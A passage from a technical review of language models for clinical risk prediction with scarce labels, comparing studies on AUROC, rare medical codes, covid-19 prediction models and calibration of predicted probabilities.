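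Zhu and colleagues' best results come from written notes. DeepSeek V3.1 had an AUROC of 0.979 for deaths in hospital when given discharge summaries. But doctors write those summaries after the outcome, and deleting words such as "deceased" doesn't remove every clue. Zhu and colleagues describe the task as classifying documents rather than predicting the future.

A fairer test used only notes from the first 24 hours of a stay. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.908 with no labels, and GatorTron, fine-tuned on 8,750 patients, scored 0.880. This is a good result for DeepSeek R1, though only 20 of the 200 test patients died. GatorTron was also at a disadvantage because the researchers gave it at most 512 tokens (about 400 words) of each patient's notes, while the prompted models could use up to 8,192.

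Five clinicians then reviewed 100 randomly chosen outputs from the best model on each of four tasks. The models had predicted the outcome for 75 patients, but it happened to only 15 of them. The models missed one patient who had the outcome. In 28% of the 60 false alarms, at least one reviewer found that the explanation contained something absent from the record or contradicted by it. Zhu and colleagues also draw conclusions about why models miss patients at risk, but they base these on the one missed case.

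### Why the results differ

| Task | General model | AUROC | Trained model | Labelled examples for training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going home within a day (Brown and colleagues) | GPT-4, five examples | 0.638 | Boosted trees | About 26,000 | 0.847 |
| Intensive care within a day (Brown and colleagues) | GPT-4, five examples | 0.610 | Boosted trees | About 354,000 | 0.894 |
| Death, from measurements (Zhu and colleagues) | GPT-4o, with examples | 0.860 | AdaCare | 10 | 0.800 |
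| Death, from measurements (Zhu and colleagues) | GPT-4o, with examples | 0.860 | AdaCare | 8,750 | 0.943 |
| Death, from first-day notes (Zhu and colleagues) | DeepSeek R1, no examples | 0.908 | GatorTron | 8,750 | 0.880 |

Differences in how many labels the trained models had explain much of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues trained theirs on tens or hundreds of thousands of labels. With thousands of labels, AdaCare also beat GPT-4o easily. Both studies therefore support using a conventional model on tables of measurements when labels are plentiful. Brown and colleagues didn't test what happens when labels are scarce.

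That doesn't explain why GPT-4 scored around 0.6 and GPT-4o 0.86. One likely reason is that the tasks differed. Brown and colleagues' intensive-care task used what staff knew when the patient arrived, such as age, vital signs and previous visits. To predict deaths, Zhu and colleagues gave the model measurements from the whole stay, including dying patients' last days. The zero-shot results in the Lang1 study fit this explanation, since DeepSeek R1 predicted deaths very well and did much worse on all the other tasks.

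The type of data probably matters too. Brown and colleagues' Vanderbilt task relied on audit logs, which record what staff did in the record system. Little has been published about how such activity relates to patients going home, so these entries may have been almost as uninformative to a general model as Bigan and Dufour's C0 and C1.

Models may also do well on public datasets because their training text included the data, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-4 did slightly worse on the public Boston data than on Vanderbilt's private records, and Bigan and Dufour's models did well on data published after their training. Still, nobody outside the companies that built the models can rule out that some learned from publications about the MIMIC patients, or from the records themselves.

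Newer models are the most hopeful explanation. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) returned to Vanderbilt to test GPT-5 mini and also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash at Weill Cornell in New York. Two of the researchers had worked on the 2025 study. The models predicted which patients sent home from the emergency department would return and be admitted within nine days, as about 1% did. Each model first summarised how ill the patient was from notes and coded data, then made the prediction.

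At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini had an AUROC of 0.789 without examples, and logistic regression had 0.799. The gap of about 0.2 from the earlier study had disappeared, but the Vanderbilt study also used a different task and dropped the audit logs and the simple prompt, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the new model. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.176 to 0.068, so either method could be clearly better.

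At Weill Cornell, Gemini scored 0.703 without examples and 0.746 with three returning and three non-returning patients in the prompt. Boosted trees scored 0.723, slightly but significantly lower than Gemini with examples (p = 0.044). A program picked the six examples as the most similar patients from about 10,000 labelled visits, roughly 125 of them followed by an admission, so a hospital with only six labelled patients couldn't do this. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemini had an advantage at Weill Cornell because the coded data there were less informative, leaving more for the notes to add. They didn't test this directly, and the two centres also used different models. About 24% of Gemini's summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the researchers' program couldn't find in the record. The researchers didn't evaluate calibration.

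A newer model isn't always better. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 0.813 when predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV from measurements alone, compared with 0.860 for the older GPT-4o.

Other studies published in 2026 are similarly mixed. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* found that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, given clinical data and brain scans without labelled examples, ranked patients about as well as an established risk score and a conventional model, which had an AUROC of 0.85. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, prompted GPT-5 performed almost as well as a smaller open model fine-tuned with LoRA. The smaller model's training labels came from later notes about the same patients, a method that requires many completed records but no manual labelling.

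In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) used a language model only to extract facts from notes about children with suspected appendicitis, and boosted trees made the diagnosis. This worked better than asking language models for the diagnosis directly, and changing the order of the sentences in a note hurt performance much less. But the researchers had generated the notes from the same table of variables that the trees use, which makes extraction easier than it would be with real notes. The variables also include length of stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives.

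Nearly all these results come from models released in 2024 or 2025, and much more capable ones are now available. One exception is *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, which compared GPT-5.3 Instant with boosted trees on deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage. The language model's decisions depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers used the ChatGPT website in March 2026, and it didn't show the exact version of the model, so a hospital can't be sure that the same wording will produce the same behaviour. The hospital would have to try several prompts on its own labelled patients, then test the best one on other labelled patients.

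## Tests on rare and newly appearing conditions

A hospital with hardly any patients who have the disease can't try several prompts on its own labelled cases. How much a language model can help then depends on what is scarce.

A disease can have few patients in a dataset even though much has been written about it. EHRSHOT's training data, for example, include just 48 people with celiac disease, which textbooks describe at length. A code can also be rare in the records used for pretraining. A model of coded records learns what a code means from the codes around it, so it learns almost nothing about a code that appears only twice in millions of records, however much doctors have written about the condition. A new disease may be missing from all of a model's training data. A similar problem arises when a patient has familiar conditions in a combination that nobody has written about.

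Tests on rare diseases may use conditions that have few patients but are well documented. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* The models named the right disease in 16% to 39% of cases, with newer models doing better. Few hospitals see these diseases, but medical books cover them. The models' training text may also have included the answers, because many people have written about the series online.

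### Codes that are rare in pretraining

*EHRAdapt* (Goncalves, Liu and Ray, 2026) addresses the problem of rare medical codes. It uses records from about 4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Northern California, from 2010 to 2018. Each record is a dated list of codes for diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures, without test results. Of the 78,384 different codes, the most common appears 87.6 million times in the training data, and the median one about 20 times.

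EHRAdapt is a small add-on to a frozen language model. It supplies one embedding, or vector, for each code, so the model can process a record without anyone writing it out as text. For a code c, the vector is

e_c = P z_c + B a_c

For the first term, a separate model, BioLORD, turns the code's written description into 768 numbers, z_c, which the matrix P converts into the language model's format. BioLORD was trained on structured medical vocabularies, so codes with similar meanings get similar numbers even if one is very rare. The second term is a correction learned from patients' records. Each code has its own 64 numbers, a_c, and all codes share the matrix B.

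Training the model to predict the next code in each record determines P, B and every a_c. Common codes influence P the most, but rare codes benefit because they use the same P. For example, if only a few records mention tularaemia, its vector can still end up near those of similar but much more common infections, even though those few records contain very little information about what its own 64 numbers should be.

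Goncalves and colleagues sorted the codes into ten groups by frequency and removed each term in turn. Removing the descriptions worsened predictions in every group, by over ten times as much for the rarest codes as for the most common. Removing the corrections worsened predictions for codes of medium to high frequency but improved them for codes that appear no more than about five times. A correction learned from so few records apparently adds more noise than information, much as a regression with too many weights overfits.

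They also shuffled the descriptions among codes of the same type, so that one diagnosis got the description of another. They measured the effect by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the code that came next. Shuffling raised the loss by only 0.042 overall, but by 2.4 in the rarest group and 3.6 in the next. In those two groups, the probability the model gave to the right code typically fell by factors of about 11 and 35.

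The overall figure hides this because every entry in the records counts equally. Half of the codes appear 20 times or fewer, so they make up at most about 0.1% of the 717 million training entries. The most common tenth of codes make up 98.6% of the test entries, and their loss rose by only 0.039. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the meaning of the descriptions hardly mattered.

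### Predicting rare infections

Goncalves and colleagues then tested whether better vectors lead to better diagnoses. The task was to use codes from the two months before a diagnosis to choose among 14 answers: seven fairly common infections such as salmonella and whooping cough, six groups of rare ones, or none of these. They trained a logistic regression head on patients from earlier years and tested it on those from the following year. Each rare group had between 59 and 268 training cases, depending on the group and year, so this is a few-shot task.

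The table gives the average AUPRC. Each range covers three language models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, except the range for the description embeddings, which covers two ways of averaging. Random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.016 on the rare groups.

| Method | Six rare groups | Seven common infections |
|---|---|---|
| Language models reading the record as text | 0.113–0.126 | 0.290–0.303 |
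| The same models after more training on Kaiser records as text | 0.088–0.117 | 0.230–0.285 |
| Average of the description embeddings | 0.148–0.162 | 0.345–0.356 |
| Random forest on counts of codes | 0.190 | 0.373 |
| EHRAdapt without descriptions | 0.191–0.206 | 0.392–0.400 |
| EHRAdapt without corrections | 0.214–0.239 | 0.402–0.416 |
| EHRAdapt | 0.233–0.247 | 0.405–0.421 |

Without the descriptions, EHRAdapt did about as well on the rare groups as a random forest, which had no pretraining. Pretraining on 4 million patients therefore helped very little with rare infections unless the model also had the meanings of the codes. The experiment doesn't quite prove that the meanings were responsible, because removing the descriptions also removes P and its 1.6 million or more weights. Goncalves and colleagues didn't repeat the shuffling test on this task.

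The corrections helped with rare infections, although they had made predictions of rare codes worse. Both results make sense if the records of patients with rare diseases contain mostly common codes. For example, in the weeks before a hepatitis A diagnosis, a patient's record may contain codes for nausea and liver tests, which are common enough for the corrections to help.

EHRAdapt leads the random forest by 0.043 to 0.057 with all three language models, but the models were tested on the same patients, with only 45 to 81 cases per rare group each year. The paper reports how much scores varied between training runs, but not how much they might vary with different patients. The groups are also broad. One includes plague, rabies, anthrax and Q fever, so a doctor given the correct group would still have to tell very different diseases apart.

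Goncalves and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but it was probably poor. Half of the patients in their data had one of the infections, a far higher share than in any real clinic. They also gave rare classes extra weight in training, and by their formula one case from the smallest group in the 2019 data counted about 17 times as much as a patient without an infection. Both choices inflate the predicted risk of a rare infection. Whooping cough also fell from 6.8% of the dataset in 2019 to 0.8% in 2021, probably because of measures against covid-19. A model that kept predicting the 2019 rate would have predicted more than eight times as many cases as there were in 2021.

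The pretraining records end before the first test patient, but they cover nine years in which doctors were diagnosing these infections. A new disease would have no earlier records. EHRAdapt could in principle give a new code a vector based only on its description, but Goncalves and colleagues didn't test this. A description would also help little until doctors had learned something about the disease.

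### Covid-19 in its first year

In early 2020, hospitals wanted predictions for covid-19, a disease with almost no past patients. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed the models that researchers produced in response in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, and updated the review as more appeared. By April 7, 2020, they had found 66 models and rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias, often because flaws in the study could make a model look better than it was.

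One of these models used 18 facts about patients at a fever clinic to identify suspected covid-19 pneumonia. Its developers fitted it to 132 patients, 26 of whom had the outcome, and reported an AUROC of 0.94 on 32 later patients. By the overfitting formula, 132 patients are enough to fit one or two weights if R² is 0.1. Another model identified severe disease among 105 children in hospital and had a perfect F1 score. Only eight of the children were severely ill, and the developers tested the model on the same children they used to build it.

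More data didn't solve the problem. The final version of the review covers research up to February 2021 and concentrates on prognosis. Wynants and colleagues assessed 381 new models and 225 tests of existing models on new patients, and counted each of these 606 as a model:

| Rating or fault | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of bias | 545 | 90% |
| Unclear risk | 32 | 5% |
| Low risk | 29 | 5% |
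| Sample too small | 408 | 67% |
| Performance badly or incompletely evaluated | 338 | 56% |
| Missing data handled badly | 290 | 48% |
| Overfitting not properly accounted for | 250 | 41% |

Small samples were the most common fault. The median new model was built on data from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome, which is more than many few-shot studies have. Most models also had faults that a bigger sample would not have fixed. Researchers published calibration plots for only 26% of the models for patients with covid-19, so most hospitals couldn't have checked whether the predicted risks were right.

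The reviewers rated the models' methods, not the size of their errors, but the AUROCs suggest that their suspicion was justified. The median AUROC for models of patients with covid-19 was 0.81, while the 22 tests that used new patients and had a low risk of bias gave AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.78. All 22 came from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre, so they are not conclusive either.

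In that study, the two best predictors of which patients would deteriorate were NEWS2, a general warning score based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, and a model that added age and lab results to NEWS2. The performance of NEWS2 is encouraging for hospitals facing a new disease, because British hospitals were using it before the pandemic and it was developed without data from covid-19 patients. Wynants and colleagues recommend updating an existing model rather than building a new one, because updating takes less data and usually gives more robust predictions.

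Eight of the 13 covid-19 models for the general population used substitute outcomes, such as hospital admission for flu or other kinds of pneumonia. This gave them far more cases to learn from, but Wynants and colleagues considered it a source of bias because risk factors for flu may not be risk factors for covid-19.

Even the better models could go out of date as new variants, vaccines and treatments changed patients' risks. These changes also break exchangeability, and Wynants and colleagues expected them to harm calibration more than ranking.

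### Language models and new diseases

The success of NEWS2 suggests that a language model could also be useful early in an epidemic. A general model's training text covers bad signs common to many lung infections, such as low oxygen and old age, but would not cover whatever is peculiar to the new disease.

No published study seems to have tested a language model on a disease that emerged after its training. GPT-4o predicted covid-19 deaths in Wuhan with an AUROC of at least 0.957, but its training text extended more than three years into the pandemic. A fairer test would give covid-19 records to a model trained only on text from before 2020.

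Researchers have tried to approximate tests on new diseases. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes a test set of hospital notes on types of disease kept out of the fine-tuning data. This shows whether a model can diagnose a disease without labelled examples of it. But the original training text of the underlying models, such as LLaMA, almost certainly mentioned those diseases, so they were new only to the fine-tuning.

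*EpiQAL* (2026) instead tested 14 models on questions drawn from 96 new articles about tropical diseases. The articles were published in March 2026, after the release of all but one of the models. The models ranked almost the same as they had on the original questions, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96. This is evidence that the best models hadn't simply memorised the older articles. However, the ranking could stay the same even if every model scored lower, and new articles about known diseases such as malaria don't test how well models handle a new disease.

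### Familiar facts in unusual combinations

A patient can also be unlike anything in the training data without having a new disease. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions, written for the study, in which the usual response is wrong. In one, a patient on blood thinners is less alert than normal. That combination usually suggests bleeding in the brain, and one option is to order a head scan. But the patient was born without a brain, so such bleeding is impossible, and the right answer is to ask for more information.

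The questions defeat familiar patterns in three ways:

- **A decisive fact:** as with the missing brain, one detail rules out the answer that the rest of the question suggests.
- **Missing information:** the usual test or treatment looks reasonable, but the question doesn't give enough information to justify it. An option to seek more information appears in 53 of the 100 questions.
- **A shifted threshold:** a lab value is near or past the usual limit for action, but the patient's circumstances mean that the limit doesn't apply.

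To test reasoning rather than obscure knowledge, Kim and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three physicians considered fair for a new medical graduate. Five other physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best language model, DeepSeek R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. When asked about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead, which is impossible.

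The researchers measured confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and checking how often the answers agreed. The models were overconfident, giving consistent answers much more often than their accuracy justified. Smaller models were generally less accurate and more overconfident.

Models from 2025 did much better when the same group repeated the test in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026). Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Its score and those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast were all statistically indistinguishable from the physicians' scores. The published interval for Claude, 74% to 76%, covers only variation between runs. The test has just 100 questions, so a different set could have moved Claude's score by up to about eight points either way. The questions are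 also public, so some may have been in the newer models' training data.

Kim and colleagues warned that inflexible reasoning could leave health systems less prepared for new diseases like covid-19. The 2026 scores weaken that warning, but neither study tests it directly, because their questions combine well-known medical facts and don't require learning about an unknown disease. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet cases like those in the questions in practice.

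Shidara and colleagues found that calibration had generally improved too, although some overconfidence remained, especially in smaller models. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude answered 11 correctly in at least 11 of the 15 runs, and five incorrectly in at least 11 runs. Its results on the other four were mixed. Passing only the mixed cases to a clinician would have missed the five that Claude usually got wrong.

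## Experiments on whether predicted probabilities can be trusted

Agreement between repeated runs is one measure that could help a clinician identify doubtful predictions. Researchers can also use the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer, ask the model to state its confidence, or train several models and compare them. A useful confidence score has to match how often the model is right, and it has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence meets the first requirement, because it is perfectly calibrated, but not the second, so its confidence doesn't help a clinician decide which answers to check.

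### Why fine-tuning causes overconfidence

Fine-tuning usually minimises the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts this loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the answer was already right. With few examples, a model soon gets all of them right, and further passes through the data mostly raise its confidence. A head with thousands of weights, such as Hegselmann and colleagues', could fit the labels of 96 patients perfectly even if the labels were random. Without a penalty on the weights, training would push every prediction for those patients towards 0 or 1.

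In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration error during the training of two image classifiers and of Llama3-8B, which they fine-tuned on science questions. In all three, the error reached its lowest point early in training and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. To counter this, they save a copy of the model at the early point and penalise later versions when their predictions move away from the copy's. But they used a validation set to find that point, and a hospital with only 48 positive cases can set few of them aside for validation.

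More labels don't reliably improve calibration. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports on a text classifier trained on labels written by a language model. The classifier's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 5% of the training data and by 6.6 points with all of it. Calibration error rose and fell across training sizes by about as much as it varied between random seeds. The training program also adjusted the probabilities using held-out data, but at the smallest training size this was only 14 items.

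Class weighting distorts probabilities in a different way. When an outcome is rare, developers often make each positive patient count more in the loss, so that the model can't do well by ignoring them. If positives count w times as much, the loss is lowest when

predicted odds = w × true odds

For an outcome with a prevalence of 0.88%, giving the two classes equal total weight requires a positive-class weight w of about 113. This inflates the predicted risks just as a balanced training sample does, so it causes false alarms more than false reassurance. Dividing the predicted odds by w corrects the inflation. Weighting also adds no information. In the celiac training data, each of the 48 positive patients would count as much as 28 negative ones, which would also amplify anything peculiar to those 48.

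A third cause is specific to pretrained models. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted science questions by whether Llama3-8B could answer them before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on six sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown questions to all known ones. Accuracy showed no clear pattern, but calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, and even one known question in five harmed it. When the model trained on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, until the model was on average more than 85% confident in both its wrong and right answers. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

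Removing a quarter of the examples the model already knew improved calibration on one set of questions and worsened it on another, so deleting them isn't a dependable fix. Wang and colleagues instead kept them and penalized confidence on any example the model already found easy. This cut Llama3-8B's calibration error by 57% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

If the same happens with patients, it would be a problem for few-shot prediction, which relies on what the model has already learned. A hospital's few labelled cases of a rare disease may be the ones that match the textbook description, and fine-tuning on them would teach the model little and mainly raise its confidence. Nobody seems to have tested this. The effect could be weaker for forecasts, because a model can't have learned a patient's future the way it learns the answer to a science question.

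Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's confidence less useful. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure before and after fine-tuning, on translation, question answering and mathematics. The measures became worse at ranking good answers above bad ones in 112 combinations and better in 104. The number of training examples, from 100 to 2,000, and the number of passes through them both affected the results considerably. The researchers couldn't predict the direction of the change from the original model, so a hospital would have to check its own fine-tuned model on labelled patient data.

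### CURA's attempt to align confidence with error

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, a different team, tried to correct overconfidence during training. They used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV to predict five outcomes, including death within seven days of leaving hospital. Their main model was BioGPT, a small language model with 347 million weights. The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on summaries labelled with the outcome, using class weights.
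2. Freeze it, and use it to turn each summary into an embedding.
3. Train 32 small neural networks, or heads, on the embeddings, and average their predictions to get the patient's risk, p.
4. While training the heads, penalise predictions whose uncertainty doesn't match their error.
5. At the same time, pull each prediction towards the event rate among the patients with the most similar embeddings.

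Steps 3 to 5 each contribute a term to the loss:

total loss = L_base + L_ind + L_coh

L_base is the usual loss with class weights. L_ind ties uncertainty to error. It measures uncertainty as

u = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and 1 when p is 50%. If a is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, then

L_ind = 0.5 × [−(1 − a) ln u − a ln(1 − u)]

A patient with a predicted 1% risk of death adds 0.05 to the loss if she lives and 1.25 if she dies, so the loss penalizes confident errors heavily.

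L_coh looks at the 200 most similar training patients (100 for some tasks). If a share q of them had the outcome,

L_coh = 0.01 × H(q) × [−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

H(q) is the uncertainty formula applied to q. It gives more weight to groups with mixed outcomes, where a new patient's outcome is least certain.

In predicting death within seven days, CURA lowered the Brier score to 0.015, from 0.032 for the same 32 heads trained with L_base alone. An ensemble that averaged five separately trained sets of heads scored 0.029. CURA also had a higher AUROC than L_base alone (0.892 compared with 0.852). Its Brier score was better on all five tasks, but the improvements should be read against the last column of this table, which is calculated from each outcome's prevalence.

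| Outcome | Prevalence | L_base alone | Ensemble | CURA | Same risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Intensive care for more than a day | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
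| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

On every task, CURA has a worse Brier score than a model that assigns all patients the average risk. CURA ranks patients well by their risk of death within seven days, so its poor score on that task must come from the probabilities themselves. Class weighting is the likely cause. Wang, Xu and colleagues used it in both CURA and the baseline, and they didn't compare CURA with a model trained without weights or with one whose odds had been divided by the class weight w. Either might have matched CURA with almost no extra work.

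Much of CURA's gain may come from partly undoing the effect of the class weights. As written in the paper, L_ind has no class weights, and more than 99% of the patients in the seven-day task survived. For a survivor, L_ind is 0.76 at a predicted risk of 30% and only 0.05 at 1%, so minimising it strongly pushes inflated risks down. Doubling the strength of L_ind lowered the Brier score further, to 0.012, which fits this explanation.

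The effect of L_coh is harder to understand. Its weight is never above 0.01, so it moves a patient's label at most a hundredth of the way towards the rate among similar patients. Yet adding only L_coh to the baseline lowered the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.023. In the full method, making it 50 times stronger raised the score only from 0.015 to 0.016. Something other than the pull towards similar patients may explain the improvement over the baseline.

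CURA was not a few-shot study either, since its seven-day task had about 323,000 hospital stays, about 2,800 of them followed by a death. Even so, a group of 200 similar patients contained only 1.8 deaths on average. If every patient had the same risk, 17% of the groups would contain no deaths, and the real share is probably higher because high-risk patients tend to resemble each other. A 48-shot model has 96 training patients, too few to form one group of 200. With groups of ten, the event rate could only change in steps of 10 percentage points, which is too coarse for a rare disease.

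Wang, Xu and colleagues also measured false reassurance, the share of patients with the outcome whose predicted risk was both low and nearly certain, which by their formula means below about 1.3%. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks. A method can lower this rate just by giving fewer patients a risk below 1.3%. But CURA also missed fewer deaths at most settings when each method handled the same number of patients automatically, which is better evidence and agrees with its higher AUROC.

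### Penalising confident mistakes with 100 notes

In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing a way to reduce overconfidence when labels are scarce. They fine-tuned Mistral NeMo to find listed facts, such as "no relief with asthma inhaler", in notes that medical students had written for a licensing exam. They trained the model once with 700 labelled notes and once with 100.

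After ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model again with a penalty for confident mistakes. The model extracted facts from each note, and a program compared them with the experts' annotations. If a fact matched the annotations poorly and the model's confidence was above a threshold, the penalty grew with both the mismatch and the confidence. Another penalty applied to facts the model missed. The researchers raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 during training because, without such adjustments, the model collapsed into repeating itself.

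With 100 notes, the extra training raised the model's F1 score on 200 test notes from 0.949 to 0.973, higher than the 0.965 that ordinary fine-tuning achieved with 700 notes. With 700 notes and the penalty, the score reached 0.983.

Calibration worsened in the 100-note model, the only one for which Abumelha and colleagues report it. Expected calibration error rose from 0.060 to 0.147 over five passes. The model had become underconfident because its accuracy, measured by partial matches, rose from 0.819 to 0.986 while its average confidence stayed at 0.84. The Brier score still improved, from 0.087 to 0.036, because the model made far fewer mistakes. But if 98.6% of the extracted facts are right, giving every fact a confidence of 0.84 would score about 0.035, so the model's confidence seems to have contained almost no information about which facts were wrong.

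Abumelha and colleagues argue that underconfidence is the safer fault in medicine. This is reasonable when underconfidence leads to a few extra checks on extracted facts. For a rare disease, however, less confidence in "no" means a higher predicted risk, so a clinician would have to follow up many more healthy patients.

Labels were also less scarce than they might seem, because each of the 100 training notes has about 14 annotated facts. The model trained on roughly 1,400 facts in total, and the researchers used another 90 notes for validation. The test notes came from the same ten clinical cases as the training notes. The answers were in the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts.

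### Comparing sources of confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence number is to ask the model for one. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared this stated confidence with the probability the model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. The study tested nine models, all released in 2024 or earlier, on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam.

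Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. GPT-3.5 usually gave its confidence as 100%, and every model tended to give round numbers above 80%. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better in all nine models. Its AUROC, which here is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, was between 0.70 and 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. When GPT-4o's token probability was above the best threshold, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. For stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%.

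Token probabilities were still generally too high, especially in small models. They are also not always available. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their developers didn't provide the probabilities at the time.

Newer models state confidence levels that better match their accuracy. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties. The average calibration error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o, the oldest of the six. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, the second-highest score, but ranked fifth in calibration because it was overconfident.

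Calibration also varied by subject, from an average error of 0.041 on skin conditions to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine. Small differences between specialties could be due to chance, because with 100 questions even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured error of 0.02 or more. The gap between 0.041 and 0.141 is large enough to matter, and a hospital that checked only overall calibration would miss it.

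Part of the problem comes from training language models to be assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, when asked for their confidence, models trained to follow instructions were worse calibrated than their base models. The conversation format made no difference, which points to this training as the cause.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers to the same question can be used to estimate confidence without access to its probabilities. But a model can consistently give the same wrong answer, as happened with Kim and colleagues' questions. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, token-based scores tended to become overconfident after fine-tuning, while agreement-based scores tended to become underconfident. A hospital that switched from one type of score to the other would therefore need a new correction.

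Ensembles compare predictions from separately trained models instead of repeated answers from one model. In the CURA experiments, an ensemble improved the Brier score only slightly, but all its members shared one fine-tuned language model and differed only in their heads. Predictions from five separately fine-tuned models might have differed in more useful ways. Even then, whatever is unusual about the 48 celiac patients would affect every model trained on them. Training each model on a different resample of the data, as Riley and colleagues did for heart attacks, shows some of this uncertainty, but it can't show how the models would perform on kinds of patients missing from the data.

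Confidence also means something different for exam questions than for forecasts. When a model gives an exam answer an 80% probability, the uncertainty is about a fact that the answer key can settle. A 20% risk of death, however, can be correct whether or not the patient dies. Token probabilities that work well on exams therefore may not be usable as risks. In Bigan and Dufour's sepsis experiment, nearly all the token probabilities were close to 0 or 1 until the researchers recalibrated them.

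### Reusing the examples in a prompt

In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) report that adding labelled examples to a prompt usually makes a model more accurate but barely improves its calibration. Like Bigan and Dufour, they correct this by reusing the same examples. A language model reads a prompt in order, so researchers can record its prediction for each example based only on the earlier ones, then compare that prediction with the label. Ten examples give ten such predictions without requiring more labels.

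One way to use these predictions is temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the model's probabilities by a single number, chosen so that the probabilities best fit the known answers. Dhar and colleagues also built Calibformer, a small network with 610,000 weights that uses the model's confidence and errors on the examples to estimate the probability that the next answer is right. They trained it on three language models and ten tasks, then applied it to other models and tasks without further training.

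The table shows calibration errors on US medical exam questions when the examples in the prompt are chosen at random. Temperature scaling here uses the predictions just described.

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Calibformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.218 | 0.086 | 0.066 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.288 | 0.072 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.113 | 0.123 | 0.041 |

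Calibformer helped most where the model was initially badly calibrated. The Gemini prompts contained only five to eight examples. Temperature scaling made Qwen and Gemini slightly worse, but fitting it differently lowered Gemini's error to 0.062.

This is promising for hospitals with few labels, but rare outcomes would be a much harder test. If 1% of patients have the disease, there is an 86% chance that 15 randomly chosen patients include nobody with it, in which case the examples can't show how well the model predicts for sick patients. Calibformer estimates whether the model's answer is right, and a model that answers "no disease" for everyone would be right 99% of the time. Class weights or a balanced sample usually make the predicted risks too high overall. Temperature scaling can't correct this for a yes-or-no outcome, because it leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged and moves all other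 predictions either towards 50% or away from it.

### Fewer false reassurances from a more cautious threshold

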